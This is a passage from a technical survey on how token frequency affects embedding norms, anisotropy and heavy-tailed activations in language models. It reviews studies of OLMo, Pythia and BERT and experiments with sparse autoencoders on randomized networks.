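Measurements fall between the two. In English text generated by GPT-2, Srivastava measured a collision entropy of 6.85 bits. Collision entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the effective number, so this corresponds to about 115 words. The effective number was about 80 words for a Spanish model and 182 for a German one. These counts exclude punctuation, and commas and full stops are so common that including them would probably lower the English figure. The spread in excess kurtosis would be about 0.46 with 115 effective tokens and about 0.28 with 300.

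The effective number depends little on how many different words a text contains. Srivastava repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output. After nine rounds, samples of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer distinct words, but their effective number had nearly doubled because function words had become less dominant.

All this applies to static embeddings. In later layers, the vector for "the" varies with context, and the spikes spread out more as context contributes more to the activation.

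### Norms and leverage

Unequal norms also affect token-aligned directions. If the embedding of token $t$ has length $r_t$ and a random direction, its contribution to the variance is proportional to $p_t r_t^2$ instead of $p_t$. The approximate leverage becomes

$$L_t \approx \frac{p_t r_t^2}{p_t r_t^2 + b},$$

with $b$ again chosen so that the leverages add up to 768. The bound on excess kurtosis is still $L_t^2/p_t - 3$. Length enters only through the leverage, whereas frequency also appears in the denominator.

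Because the total leverage is fixed, lengthening some embeddings takes leverage away from the others. To see the size of the effect, let length change steadily with rank $t$. If it grows as $t^{0.1}$, the last token in the ranking is about three times as long as the first. If it shrinks as $t^{-0.1}$, the last is about a third as long. The approximate lower bounds on excess kurtosis are:

| Rank | Rare tokens longer | Equal lengths | Rare tokens shorter |
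|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 | 93 | 105 |
| 100 | 165 | 360 | 580 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 145 | 210 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 15 | 8 |
| 50,257 | 7 | 0.8 | −1.8 |
| Highest value | 165, at rank 104 | 365, at rank 129 | 630, at rank 163 |

Giving rare tokens longer embeddings raises the bound for the rarest tokens, but it lowers the peak by more than half. The long tail of the vocabulary then adds more background variance along every direction, so moderately common tokens stand out less. Giving rare tokens shorter embeddings shrinks the background and raises the peak to about 630, but the rarest tokens are then so close to the background that the bound becomes useless for them.

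These length differences have only a modest effect along random directions, where the mixture formula gives an excess kurtosis of about 1.2 in both cases. But the same threefold range of lengths changes the highest bound for a token-aligned direction by a factor of almost four.

Very rare tokens would have the heaviest tails only if embedding length depended much more strongly on frequency. If length grew as the square root of rank, $p_t r_t^2$ would be the same for every token and each would have a leverage of 0.015. The bound would then increase with rank throughout the vocabulary, reaching about 130 for the last token, but that token's embedding would have to be 224 times as long as the first token's.

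A real model's training determines which column of the table it is closest to. Yokoi and colleagues link longer vectors for frequent words to the standard next-word training objective, and longer vectors for rare words to skip-gram with negative sampling, an older method for training word embeddings. Normalizing the rows of static embeddings puts any model in the middle column. This removes the effect of unequal lengths but not the single-token bound, so normalizing activations before measuring kurtosis doesn't control for token frequency.

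### Anisotropy and kurtosis

Researchers often describe embedding spaces as anisotropic, but anisotropy and heavy tails can each occur without the other. Anisotropy concerns the mean and the variances, whereas excess kurtosis, which measures heavy tails, depends on the fourth moment about the mean relative to the square of the variance.

A Gaussian cloud can be extremely anisotropic without having heavy tails in any direction. If its mean vector is ten times as long as the typical distance of a point from the mean, two random points have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Stretching the cloud a hundredfold along one axis would also make its variances extremely uneven, but the excess kurtosis would still be exactly zero in every direction, because any projection of a Gaussian is Gaussian. Conversely, a whitened dataset has no anisotropy, yet it can contain a token-aligned direction with an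 excess kurtosis of 365.

Centring and whitening remove anisotropy very effectively. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* measured the mean cosine between 2,000 randomly chosen vectors in each of seven embedding models. Before whitening, the mean cosine was 0.059 for the static embeddings word2vec and 0.192 for GloVe, which is also static, and anisotropy was far more severe in the contextual models. After whitening, the mean cosine was between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models.

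Centering and whitening don't remove heavy tails, for the same reason that they don't change a token's leverage. Up to a constant shift, any projection of the whitened data is also a projection of the original data along another direction, so any kurtosis found along some direction before whitening can still be found along some direction afterwards.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, rely on this remaining structure. They took 300-dimensional skip-gram word embeddings and compared the axes found by ICA with those found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. Within each set, the coordinates were uncorrelated and had variance 1, but the ICA coordinates were far less Gaussian. The ICA axes were also easier to interpret. For example, the top words on one were "dishes", "meat" and "noodles".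 The analysis counted each word once, so the skewed word frequencies of running text didn't directly affect these statistics.

Whitening changes which directions count as ordinary, because a random direction in the whitened space isn't uniformly random in the original one. After occurrence-weighted whitening, a token's length is its distance from the mean in standard deviations along its token-aligned direction. For random embeddings in GPT-2 Small that start with equal lengths, whitening makes the lengths unequal, at about 3 for the most common token and about 38 for the rarest. Applying the mixture formula to these whitened lengths gives an excess kurtosis of about 1.8 along random directions.

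Yokoi and colleagues saw the same trend in GloVe's 500 most frequent words. Rarer words had longer vectors after frequency-weighted whitening, but not after uniform whitening. They attribute the trend to the information that rarer words carry. Random embeddings would show a similar trend, so the trend alone is weak evidence that training encoded that information.

### A direction that encodes frequency

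Shravan summarises earlier work that found a well-known form of anisotropy, in which word vectors share a few dominant directions that encode how common a word is. In running text, such directions may produce light tails, even though they seem an obvious source of heavy ones.

If a token's projection is linear in its log frequency, then under Zipf's law it is also linear in its log rank. When tokens are weighted by how often they occur, the token at rank $t$ has a probability proportional to $1/t$, so ranks 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 each hold about the same amount of text. Log rank is therefore close to uniformly distributed. A uniform distribution has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, so the direction has lighter tails than a Gaussian.

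Vocabulary weighting counts every rank equally. Half the vocabulary has ranks $t$ between $V/2$ and $V$, a quarter has ranks between $V/4$ and $V/2$, and so on. The distribution of $\log(V/t)$ therefore closely approximates an exponential distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of +6. The outliers are the few rows of the embedding matrix that belong to the most common tokens.

A single direction can therefore be light-tailed in activations and heavy-tailed in the embedding matrix, even though the embeddings are the same. In a trained model, other variation would weaken both results. If independent Gaussian variation made up half the variance along the direction, it would divide both excess kurtosis values by four, to −0.3 and +1.5.

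### A displacement shared by rare tokens

Frequency can produce heavy tails in running text if its effect is closer to a sudden step than a gradual change. Yokoi and colleagues cite several studies that found word vectors cluster by frequency. For example, suppose every token beyond frequency rank 10,000 has the same vector added to its embedding. These 40,257 tokens make up 80% of the vocabulary but only about 14% of occurrences.

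Along the direction of the shared vector, the whole group acts like a single token with the group's combined share of the text, so the on/off formula gives an excess kurtosis of about 2.2. A group of tens of thousands of tokens is simply too common to produce very heavy tails, but the value rises quickly as the group becomes rarer:

| Tokens beyond rank | Share of occurrences | Excess kurtosis, displacement alone | Excess kurtosis, displacement of 5 standard deviations |
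|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 14% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 8.1% | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| 30,000 | 4.5% | 17 | 4.6 |
| 40,000 | 2.0% | 45 | 4.9 |
| 50,000 | 0.04% | 2,200 | 0.3 |

The third column assumes that nothing else varies along the direction, which is unrealistic for small groups. The last column adds independent Gaussian variation and sets the displacement at five times that variation's standard deviation. The excess kurtosis then peaks at about 5, when the group makes up about 3% of the text, and falls for rarer groups because they contribute too little of the variance. To contribute half the variance, the 257 tokens beyond rank 50,000 would need a displacement of about 47 standard deviations, while the group beyond rank 10,000 would need about 3.

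This direction's extreme values would come from thousands of rare tokens with no shared meaning, so it wouldn't identify a particular token as a token-aligned direction does. A researcher reading the top examples might look for a topic or style that isn't there.

These numbers depend more on the frequency curve than the single-token bound does. *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025) reports that real rank-frequency plots often consist of segments with different slopes, so estimates of how much text the rare tokens cover may be wrong if they use a single exponent. If shares fall as $1/t^{0.9}$, tokens beyond rank 10,000 make up 22% of occurrences and the displacement alone gives an excess kurtosis of −0.2. If shares fall as $1/t^{1.1}$, those tokens make up 8% and the excess kurtosis is about 7.

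## Measurements of how embeddings depend on token frequency

How strongly token frequency affects a real model depends on how long its embeddings are at each frequency and on whether rare tokens share a displacement. Researchers have measured both, but in different matrices and at different stages of training, and their results differ even on whether common tokens have longer or shorter embeddings than rare ones. They measured lengths, distances and angles rather than kurtosis, so their results can only narrow down which theoretical case applies to a given model.

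### Early findings

In 2018 Mu and Viswanath proposed improving static word embeddings by removing their dominant directions. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as assuming that the top singular directions encode word frequency rather than meaning. Mu and Viswanath's measure of isotropy is a sum over the vocabulary, so each word counts once.

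According to a summary by Diehl Martinez and colleagues, Gao and colleagues (2019) found that training a language model pushes infrequent tokens in the negative direction of most hidden states (the model's activations), so that they cluster together whatever they mean. Biś and colleagues (2021) described a drift shared by all tokens, and found that subtracting the average vector left the representations almost isotropic. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) trace this drift to the softmax, the function that turns a model's output scores into probabilities, which keeps updating rare and unused tokens in a consistent direction. The 2019 and 2021 accounts both describe how training moves the rows of the embedding matrix, so they correspond to vocabulary weighting.

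Work on the older skip-gram embeddings looked at length instead. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, trained 300-dimensional vectors on text8, a corpus of 17 million occurrences and 254,000 distinct words. They compared each vector's squared length with the word's information gain, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} p(w'\mid w)\,\log\frac{p(w'\mid w)}{p(w')} .$$

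Here $p(w')$ is the share of word $w'$ in the corpus and $p(w'\mid w)$ is its share among the neighbours of $w$. The divergence is near zero for a word that can appear next to anything (0.04 for "the") and large for a word with unusual neighbours (11.31 for "rajonas"). Among words with more than 1,000 occurrences, a linear fit between information gain and squared length had an $R^2$ of 0.83.

The skip-gram model predicts a word's neighbours from dot products with the word's vector, and a longer vector shifts the prediction further from the corpus average. Rare words tend to have more distinctive neighbours, which may be why they also tend to have longer vectors.

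Oyama and colleagues concluded that sampling error accounts for much of this trend, especially among rare words. With a window of five words on each side, a word that occurs once has only ten neighbours, so its neighbour distribution looks very distinctive even if the neighbours are random. The researchers shuffled the corpus ten times, which destroys all real associations, and the divergence of rare words was still very large.

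They estimated the bias in squared length from the lowest values among words of similar frequency and subtracted it, because retraining the embeddings on shuffled text would have taken too much compute. The corrected lengths separated proper nouns from verbs better, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.656 to 0.842, where 0.5 is chance. The correction matters when interpreting length as meaning, but not when measuring kurtosis, which depends on the model's uncorrected lengths.

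In these comparisons each word counts once. The theory behind them weights each word by how often it occurs, both in the mean it subtracts and in the covariance matrix it uses to measure length.

### Input, output and tied matrices

Besides its input embedding matrix, a language model has an output matrix. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector in the output matrix with the final activation. Some models use one matrix for both purposes, which is called weight tying. These include GPT-2, Google's Gemma models, and the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use separate matrices.

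*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It plots the length of each token's embedding against the token's log frequency after 10,000 training steps, or 20 billion token occurrences. The plot has one point per token, so it corresponds to vocabulary weighting.

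The untied input embeddings had barely moved from their initial values, and most had lengths between about 0.8 and 1.0. The untied output embeddings had changed a great deal. Their lengths rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell for the most common tokens. Lengths in the tied matrix followed the same pattern.

The turning point is hard to place in the frequency ranking because Lopardo and colleagues took their counts from an unnamed dataset of English text. If a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens followed Zipf's law exactly, a token that occurs 10,000 times would rank about 88th in a corpus of 10 million tokens and about 8,800th in a corpus of a billion. The longest embeddings could therefore belong to the moderately common tokens that have the highest kurtosis bound, or to much rarer ones.

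Other comparisons also support the view that the tied matrix resembles the untied output matrix more than the untied input matrix. After fitting the best linear map between each pair of matrices, Lopardo and colleagues found that the tied matrix had a mean cosine similarity of 0.719 with the output matrix and 0.525 with the input matrix. The tied matrix also shared 73% of each token's ten nearest neighbours with the output matrix and 50% with the input matrix. The two versions of OLMo-1B were trained on different editions of the data, so tying was not the only difference. Even so, GPT-2's embedding matrix probably has the length pattern of an output matrix, because its weights are tied.

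The input embeddings may not keep their nearly constant lengths later in training. By step 20,000, the untied input embeddings of OLMo-1B had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with their starting values, compared with about 0.56 for the output embeddings. In Pythia-1B, an untied model from the research group EleutherAI, both matrices had turned far from their starting values by the end of training, with average cosines of 0.32 for the input embeddings and 0.21 for the output embeddings. Cosine ignores length, so these figures don't show how the lengths in a fully trained input matrix depend on token frequency.

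### How often a row receives a gradient

The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights, reaches input and output rows very differently. Let $h$ be the final activation at some position, $w_i$ the output row for token $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that the model gives to token $i$ as the next token. With the standard training objective, plain gradient descent changes the row by

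$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y_i - q_i)\,h ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ actually comes next and 0 otherwise. The correct token's row moves towards the activation, and every other row moves away from it in proportion to its predicted probability.

Early in training the model gives every token a probability of about $1/V$. Suppose also that the average activation is some vector $m$ regardless of which token comes next. Averaged over text, the change is then

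$$\Delta w_i \approx \eta\left(p_i - \frac{1}{V}\right) m .$$

Tokens that make up more than $1/V$ of the text move towards $m$, and the others move away. Under Zipf's law with 50,257 tokens, the dividing line is at about rank 4,400, so about 91% of the vocabulary moves away from $m$. This would produce the shared displacement of rare tokens that Gao and colleagues described.

Plain gradient descent cannot move the vocabulary-weighted mean of the output embeddings. The values of $y_i$ and the values of $q_i$ each add up to 1 at every position, so the changes to the output rows cancel. The occurrence-weighted mean moves towards $m$, because it gives more weight to common tokens. Most language models use adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's step by a running measure of its gradient size. This makes the steps of rare tokens larger relative to those of common ones,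 so the changes no longer cancel and the vocabulary-weighted mean can drift too.

An untied input row receives a gradient only when its token appears in the text, whereas every output row receives a contribution from every predicted position. OLMo-1B processed about 2 million tokens per step. If their frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the most common token would appear about 175,000 times in each step and the rarest three or four times. A token that never occurs gets no input gradient, but if the weights are tied, the output gradient still pushes its row away from the activations at every position.

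Lopardo and colleagues trained an OLMo-1B with tied embeddings for 1,000 steps and measured how much the input and output sides contributed to the embedding matrix's gradient. The output side supplied about 70% of the total gradient norm and the input side about 30%. They then trained another tied model with the input gradient multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the tied matrix's similarity to an untied model's output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369, and its similarity to the untied model's input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222.

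They take this as causal evidence that the gradient imbalance shapes the matrix. The changes are in the predicted direction but very small. If the original 70:30 split had persisted, a fivefold increase in the input side's gradient would have raised its share to about 68%, yet the matrix still resembled an output matrix. The experiment, which used only one training run per setting, supports a role for gradient size but leaves most of the resemblance unexplained.

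Weight decay may also influence embedding lengths. It multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every step, even when the weight receives no gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a row that received no gradient would shrink to 67% of its length in 10,000 steps. Rows of common tokens can regain length from their gradients, so decay could make the lengths of untied input embeddings rise with frequency. Some training recipes exempt embeddings from decay. None of the measurements here, including the OLMo comparison, varied weight decay, so its contribution is unknown.

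The rise and fall in output lengths may have two causes. In a model without a separate bias for each token, the output row has to encode how common the token is. A token that is a hundred times as probable as another needs a score higher by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, which favours longer rows for common tokens. But the most common words carry little information about their neighbours (the information gain for "the" is 0.04), so their rows may need less of the component that responds to context. This explanation fits the shape of the curve, but it is a conjecture.

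### The correlation of −0.5 in causal decoders

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about −0.5 between a token's log frequency and how much its embedding moves during training. The result is for causal decoders, which are models that predict each token from the preceding text. The paper introduces it by citing earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings, so a reader could mistake it for a correlation with length.

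For each token, they collected its embedding at a series of training checkpoints after the initial warm-up phase, averaged these vectors, and calculated the mean distance of the vectors from that average. This mean distance falls as log frequency rises. A longer embedding can have a smaller mean distance than a shorter one. For example, if a token's embedding were (3, 4) at every checkpoint, its length would be 5 and its mean distance would be 0. If another token's embedding alternated between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), its length and mean distance would both be 1.

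The correlation of −0.5 applies to four Pythia models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and two SmolLM2 models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion. Each token counts once, and a linear fit explains about a quarter of the variation between tokens. The relationship was much weaker in EuroBERT, a family of multilingual models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides. The correlation was about −0.2 in the 210-million-parameter version and about +0.1 in the 610-million-parameter version. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the masked-word objective and the deliberate balancing of languages may have weakened the effect.

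They interpret the distances as random movement around a settled position, with frequent tokens confined more tightly. Slow, steady movement would also produce large distances. If an embedding travels a total distance $D$ in a straight line at constant speed, its mean distance from its own average is $D/4$. Rare tokens receive fewer input gradients and may take longer to settle, so part of the correlation could come from embeddings that had not yet settled. Starting the measurements after the warm-up reduces this problem more for common tokens than for rare ones.

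### Length and spread in context

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, studied how each token's activations vary with context. They split the mean squared length of a token's activations into two parts:

$$Q_t = M_t + V_t .$$

$M_t$ is the squared length of the token's mean activation, and $V_t$ is the variance of its activations around that mean across contexts, summed over all dimensions. Together they add up to the mean squared length of the token's activations. In the sixth layer of BERT-base, an older masked-word model, this total was similar for "once" (494) and "winked" (486). $M_t$ was 240 for "once" and 405 for "winked", while $V_t$ was 254 for "once" and 81 for "winked".

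The same pattern held across the vocabulary. In this layer of BERT, the total $Q_t$ hardly changed as log frequency increased, while $M_t$ fell and $V_t$ rose. Frequent tokens therefore had shorter average vectors but varied more between contexts. $Q_t$ is stable at least partly because BERT normalizes activations at the end of each block. GPT-2 instead normalizes them before each layer's computation and leaves the residual stream unconstrained. Its trade-off was weaker, with a steepest slope of $V_t$ against $M_t$ across layers of about −0.2, compared with about −1 in BERT.

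Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the activations of frequent tokens varied more between contexts than those of less frequent tokens. This complicates how Bernas and colleagues interpret their distances. They suggest that confining frequent tokens limits the variance available to the model when it processes text. But an embedding can change very little during training while attention and the later layers turn it into very different activations in different contexts.

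Yamagiwa and Shimodaira used about 12 million occurrences of about 24,000 tokens from a collection of books. They counted each token once in their frequency regressions. They also divided the total variance into variation between tokens' mean activations and variation within each token, weighting by occurrence. In all six models they tested, from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, the between-token share fell with depth. They included only tokens with 10 to 100,000 occurrences. Under Zipf's law, the upper limit would exclude only about eleven tokens, but those would make up about 28% of the text, so this split doesn't cover all running text.

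The relationships with frequency, with each token or word counted once, were:

| Work | Quantity | As frequency rises |
|---|---|---|
| Oyama and colleagues | Squared length of skip-gram vectors | Falls |
| Lopardo and colleagues | Length of untied input embeddings in OLMo-1B, early in training | Almost flat |
| Lopardo and colleagues | Length of output and tied embeddings in OLMo-1B, early in training | Rises, then falls |
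| Bernas and colleagues | Movement of an embedding between checkpoints, causal decoders | Falls |
| Yamagiwa and Shimodaira | Squared length of a token's mean activation, middle layer of BERT-base | Falls |
| Yamagiwa and Shimodaira | Variation of a token's activations between contexts, middle layer of BERT-base | Rises |

None of these results gives the length of every embedding in a fully trained GPT-2, which is what the leverage calculation would need.

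### Does token frequency cause anisotropy?

Gao and Biś each attribute anisotropy to training on a vocabulary with many rare tokens. Godey and colleagues argue that self-attention produces it even without such a vocabulary. They measure anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between two activations sampled uniformly from a dataset. For text, this sampling in effect weights each token by how often it occurs.

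If every activation is scaled to length 1, the expected cosine between two independent draws equals the squared length of the mean scaled activation. An average cosine of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a mean of length about 0.45. The dispute is about what causes this common mean, which the kurtosis formula subtracts.

Godey and colleagues first tested models that take characters or bytes as input instead of word pieces from a large vocabulary. All of them were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predicted only characters or bytes appeared even more so. This weakens the rare-token explanation but doesn't rule it out, because bytes also differ greatly in frequency, and 13 of the 256 possible values are never used in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding.

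Speech and images are a stronger test because their inputs are not tokens from a text vocabulary. In the three speech models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the vision transformers were also anisotropic in some layers, but one of them, MiT, was close to isotropic. The convolutional network ResNet-50 was anisotropic in its earlier layers. Anisotropy therefore does not require a skewed text vocabulary, but self-attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Calling anisotropy inherent to transformers overstates these results. Lopardo and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Machina and Mercer, *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, which found less anisotropy in the untied Pythia models than in tied models.

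To look for a mechanism, Godey and colleagues passed random sequences through an untrained BERT block. They drew tokens uniformly from the vocabulary to remove the frequency skew, and added a common vector of varying length to every input. At every vector length, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs. Longer vectors also concentrated attention on fewer positions.

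Godey and colleagues then followed a BERT model through training. Attention compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from other positions. As training progressed, the average query and average key in most attention heads came to point in similar or opposite directions, and attention became sharper. They propose that training favours sharp attention and creates common directions to achieve it, but acknowledge that they found correlations without identifying causes. This BERT model also learned from text with skewed token frequencies, so its training history can't separate this explanation from one based on token frequency.

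Bernas and colleagues argue from geometry that frequency plays a role. They assume that a token's possible vectors lie on a smooth curved surface and that frequent tokens stay close to one point on it. A vector that moves a small distance $t$ from that point along the surface leaves the tangent plane by a distance of order $t^2$. If $t$ is 0.1, that distance is of order 0.01. Weight gradients show the same difference in scale, so training mostly strengthens the directions in the tangent plane, and a few of them come to dominate.

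Bernas and colleagues tested this in ten models by finding the main directions of variation in early activations and measuring the gradients along them. The gradient energy per dimension was often at least ten times that in the comparison directions, especially early in training. But a weight gradient is a product of the centred activation and the error signal, so it tends to be larger where activations vary more, whatever the token frequencies. They matched the number of comparison directions but not their variance, and they did not alter token frequencies, so the result is weak evidence that frequency is the cause.

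In the six models that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira studied, the common mean generally accounted for a larger share of the mean squared length in deeper layers, so the blocks must add to any anisotropy already present in the embedding matrix. These measurements don't show whether the blocks would still do this after training on tokens of equal frequency. For language models, the evidence is compatible with both causes operating at once.

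### Syntactic smoothing

Diehl Martinez and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of frequency by changing the training objective. Normally the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Their method, syntactic smoothing, moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the target to other tokens, favouring those with a similar distribution over 12 parts of speech. When the correct token is a frequent noun, rare nouns receive part of the target, so $y_i$ in the gradient formula is above 0 for a rare noun even where it doesn't occur. This offsets some of the usual push of its embedding away from the activation.

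They trained a small RoBERTa-style model with 8 layers and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens on about 10 million words. They measured frequency bias on pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. The bias is the difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the more frequent tokens and its accuracy when the ungrammatical sentence does. They measured anisotropy as the average cosine between activations, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the layers.

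| Training | Frequency bias | Anisotropy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.8 | 51.3 |
| Uniform smoothing, $\alpha=0.2$ | 5.5 | 40.2 |
| Uniform smoothing, $\alpha=0.5$ | 2.7 | 40.3 |
| Syntactic smoothing, $\alpha=0.2$ | 2.9 | 39.7 |
| Syntactic smoothing, $\alpha=0.5$ | −0.2 | 33.8 |
| Syntactic smoothing, $\alpha$ falling from 0.2 to 0 | 7.4 | 39.9 |
| Syntactic smoothing, $\alpha$ falling from 0.5 to 0 | 5.7 | 34.5 |
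| Syntactic smoothing, $\alpha$ falling from 0.8 to 0 | 5.2 | 31.0 |

Their formula for anisotropy uses pairs of tokens sampled from the vocabulary, but they describe taking 1,000 pairs of random tokens, with surrounding context, from the training set. They probably sampled by occurrence, though the description is ambiguous.

Uniform smoothing, which ignores grammar, accounts for a large part of the improvement. With $\alpha=0.2$, it gives each incorrect token a target probability of about 0.0024% at every prediction. That is about twice the share of text that the rarest of 8,192 tokens would have under Zipf's law, so uniform smoothing greatly increases the training signal for rare tokens.

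Diehl Martinez and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between frequency bias and anisotropy across checkpoints from the second half of training, but successive checkpoints of one model are not independent observations. Across the eight final models in the table, the correlation is about 0.60, and it drops to about 0.16 without the standard model. The least anisotropic model had a frequency bias of 5.2, and the average cosine was still 0.34 in the model with almost no frequency bias.

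The experiment shows that changing the training signal can reduce anisotropy, which the correlational studies can't establish. It doesn't isolate frequency as the cause, because smoothing changes the target at every prediction. Smoothing also doesn't change how often tokens appear in the input, so the single-token bound on kurtosis still applies.

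## Experiments with untrained networks and synthetic data

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so any structure in its activations must come from the input or the architecture. Running it on the same text as a trained network, with the same skewed token frequencies, can therefore show how much structure token identity alone produces. The experiments below test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and don't report kurtosis, so they provide only indirect evidence about heavy tails.

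### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues worked with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a re-randomized model, in which Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaces every weight matrix, including the embeddings
- a re-randomized model that keeps the trained embedding and output matrices
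- the "step-0" model, with the weights it had before training
- a control, which is the trained model with a new random vector in place of the token's embedding at every occurrence

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens. Its dictionary had 64 times as many directions, called latents, as the activation has dimensions. At each position, the SAE used only the 32 most active latents, a design called TopK.

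To score a latent, Heap and colleagues had a large language model (Llama 3.1 70B) read text that activated it and write an explanation. The model then used the explanation to judge which tokens in new examples had been marked correctly. They scored 100 latents per SAE and reported the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance at every layer tested. The SAEs also reconstructed the randomized models' activations about as well as the trained model's, but often did far worse on the control.

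The re-randomized models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did. Heap and colleagues suggest that the size of the weights may explain this, because they drew the random weights with the same variance as the trained matrices. A re-randomized network therefore retains something from training, even though every weight is random.

Randomized versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively poorly, but the gap between randomized and trained models narrowed as model size increased. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had earlier trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights. They found many single-token features but couldn't make sense of the others, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the token distribution alone does. Interpretability scores separated their trained and random models well.

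Larger models get larger dictionaries, which could explain the effect of size. The SAE for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while the one for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144. But a high interpretability score evidently doesn't require a latent for every token. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only 4,096 latents, twice the number of dimensions, and their scores were similar to those of the full-sized SAEs.

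### What the control removes

In the control, each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so two occurrences of "vegetables" get unrelated vectors. The explaining model still receives ordinary text, but the network being studied receives only noise. Where a latent fires therefore has no consistent relation to the words in the text, and no explanation can predict it.

The near-chance scores show that the scoring method does not find a convincing pattern in every set of activations, and that the randomized models' high scores depend on each token having the same vector whenever it appears.

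The explanations for the control's latents mostly mention function words and punctuation. A random sample of text positions would produce similar explanations because these tokens are so common. Token frequency therefore affects what a researcher sees in the top examples even when the activations contain no information about tokens.

However, the control removes token identity, context and frequency together, so it can't show which of them matters. The noise may also be much larger than the embeddings it replaces. A standard Gaussian vector with Pythia-6.9B's 4,096 entries has a length of about 64, whereas Lopardo and colleagues measured lengths close to 1 for the untied input embeddings in OLMo-1B. If Pythia's embeddings are similarly short, the noise could outweigh most of what the layers add to the residual stream.

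### One token or many

Heap and colleagues suspected that trained and randomized models earned similar scores with different kinds of latents. To check, they took the examples that activated each latent most strongly and calculated the share $a_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log a_t .$$

It is zero if the latent fires on only one token and grows as its activation spreads over more tokens.

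The average entropy rose with depth in the trained model. It didn't rise in the same way in the randomized models, where it generally stayed below that of both the trained model and the control. The control's entropy was high throughout.

For four of the versions, Heap and colleagues also published details of two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers of Pythia-6.9B. Averaging those 16 latents per version gives:

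| Version | Interpretability score | Token entropy, layers 0–8 | Token entropy, layers 12–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The entropies appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1. These averages come from very few latents, but the pattern is clear. In the early layers, the trained model's latents are as concentrated on single tokens as those of a random network, and the two begin to differ at about layer 12.

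Some latents in the randomized models respond to "vegetables", "record" or the ampersand. Others respond to words with no obvious connection, such as "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". In the trained model, one latent in layer 16 responds to house numbers in European street addresses, and another in layer 20 responds to parts of celebrities' names. Both fire on many different tokens yet score at least 0.90. Latents with both high entropy and a high score were characteristic of the trained model. In the randomized models, higher entropy generally went with a lower score.

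The interpretability score is therefore higher for simple latents. In layers 12 to 28, the trained model's ten published latents average 0.81, below the 0.89 and 0.90 of the two randomized versions. A high score also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. One latent in a randomized model fired on the fragment "cou" in all five published examples, as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". Its explanation scored 0.95 even though it described polite expressions of gratitude.

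*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* found a similar trend with depth in trained models. Among 3.5 million features from five models, those that fired on one token and its variants were concentrated in layer 0. GPT-2 Small showed a sharp change in the early layers.

A latent with low entropy may still depend on context. A latent that fired on "bank" only in texts about rivers would have an entropy of zero, because the measure doesn't count the occurrences of "bank" that didn't activate it. One latent in the trained model's layer 8 has an entropy of 0.10, but its examples all come from fiction and its explanation describes quotation marks that open dialogue. Entropy therefore tends to overstate how much of a trained model's structure reflects token identity alone.

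### Why random layers keep sparse structure

Heap and colleagues built toy models of two possible explanations for their results. Random layers may preserve sparse structure already in the input, or they may create or amplify it.

For preservation, suppose an input $x$ combines a few active signals $z$ through a matrix $D$, plus a little Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

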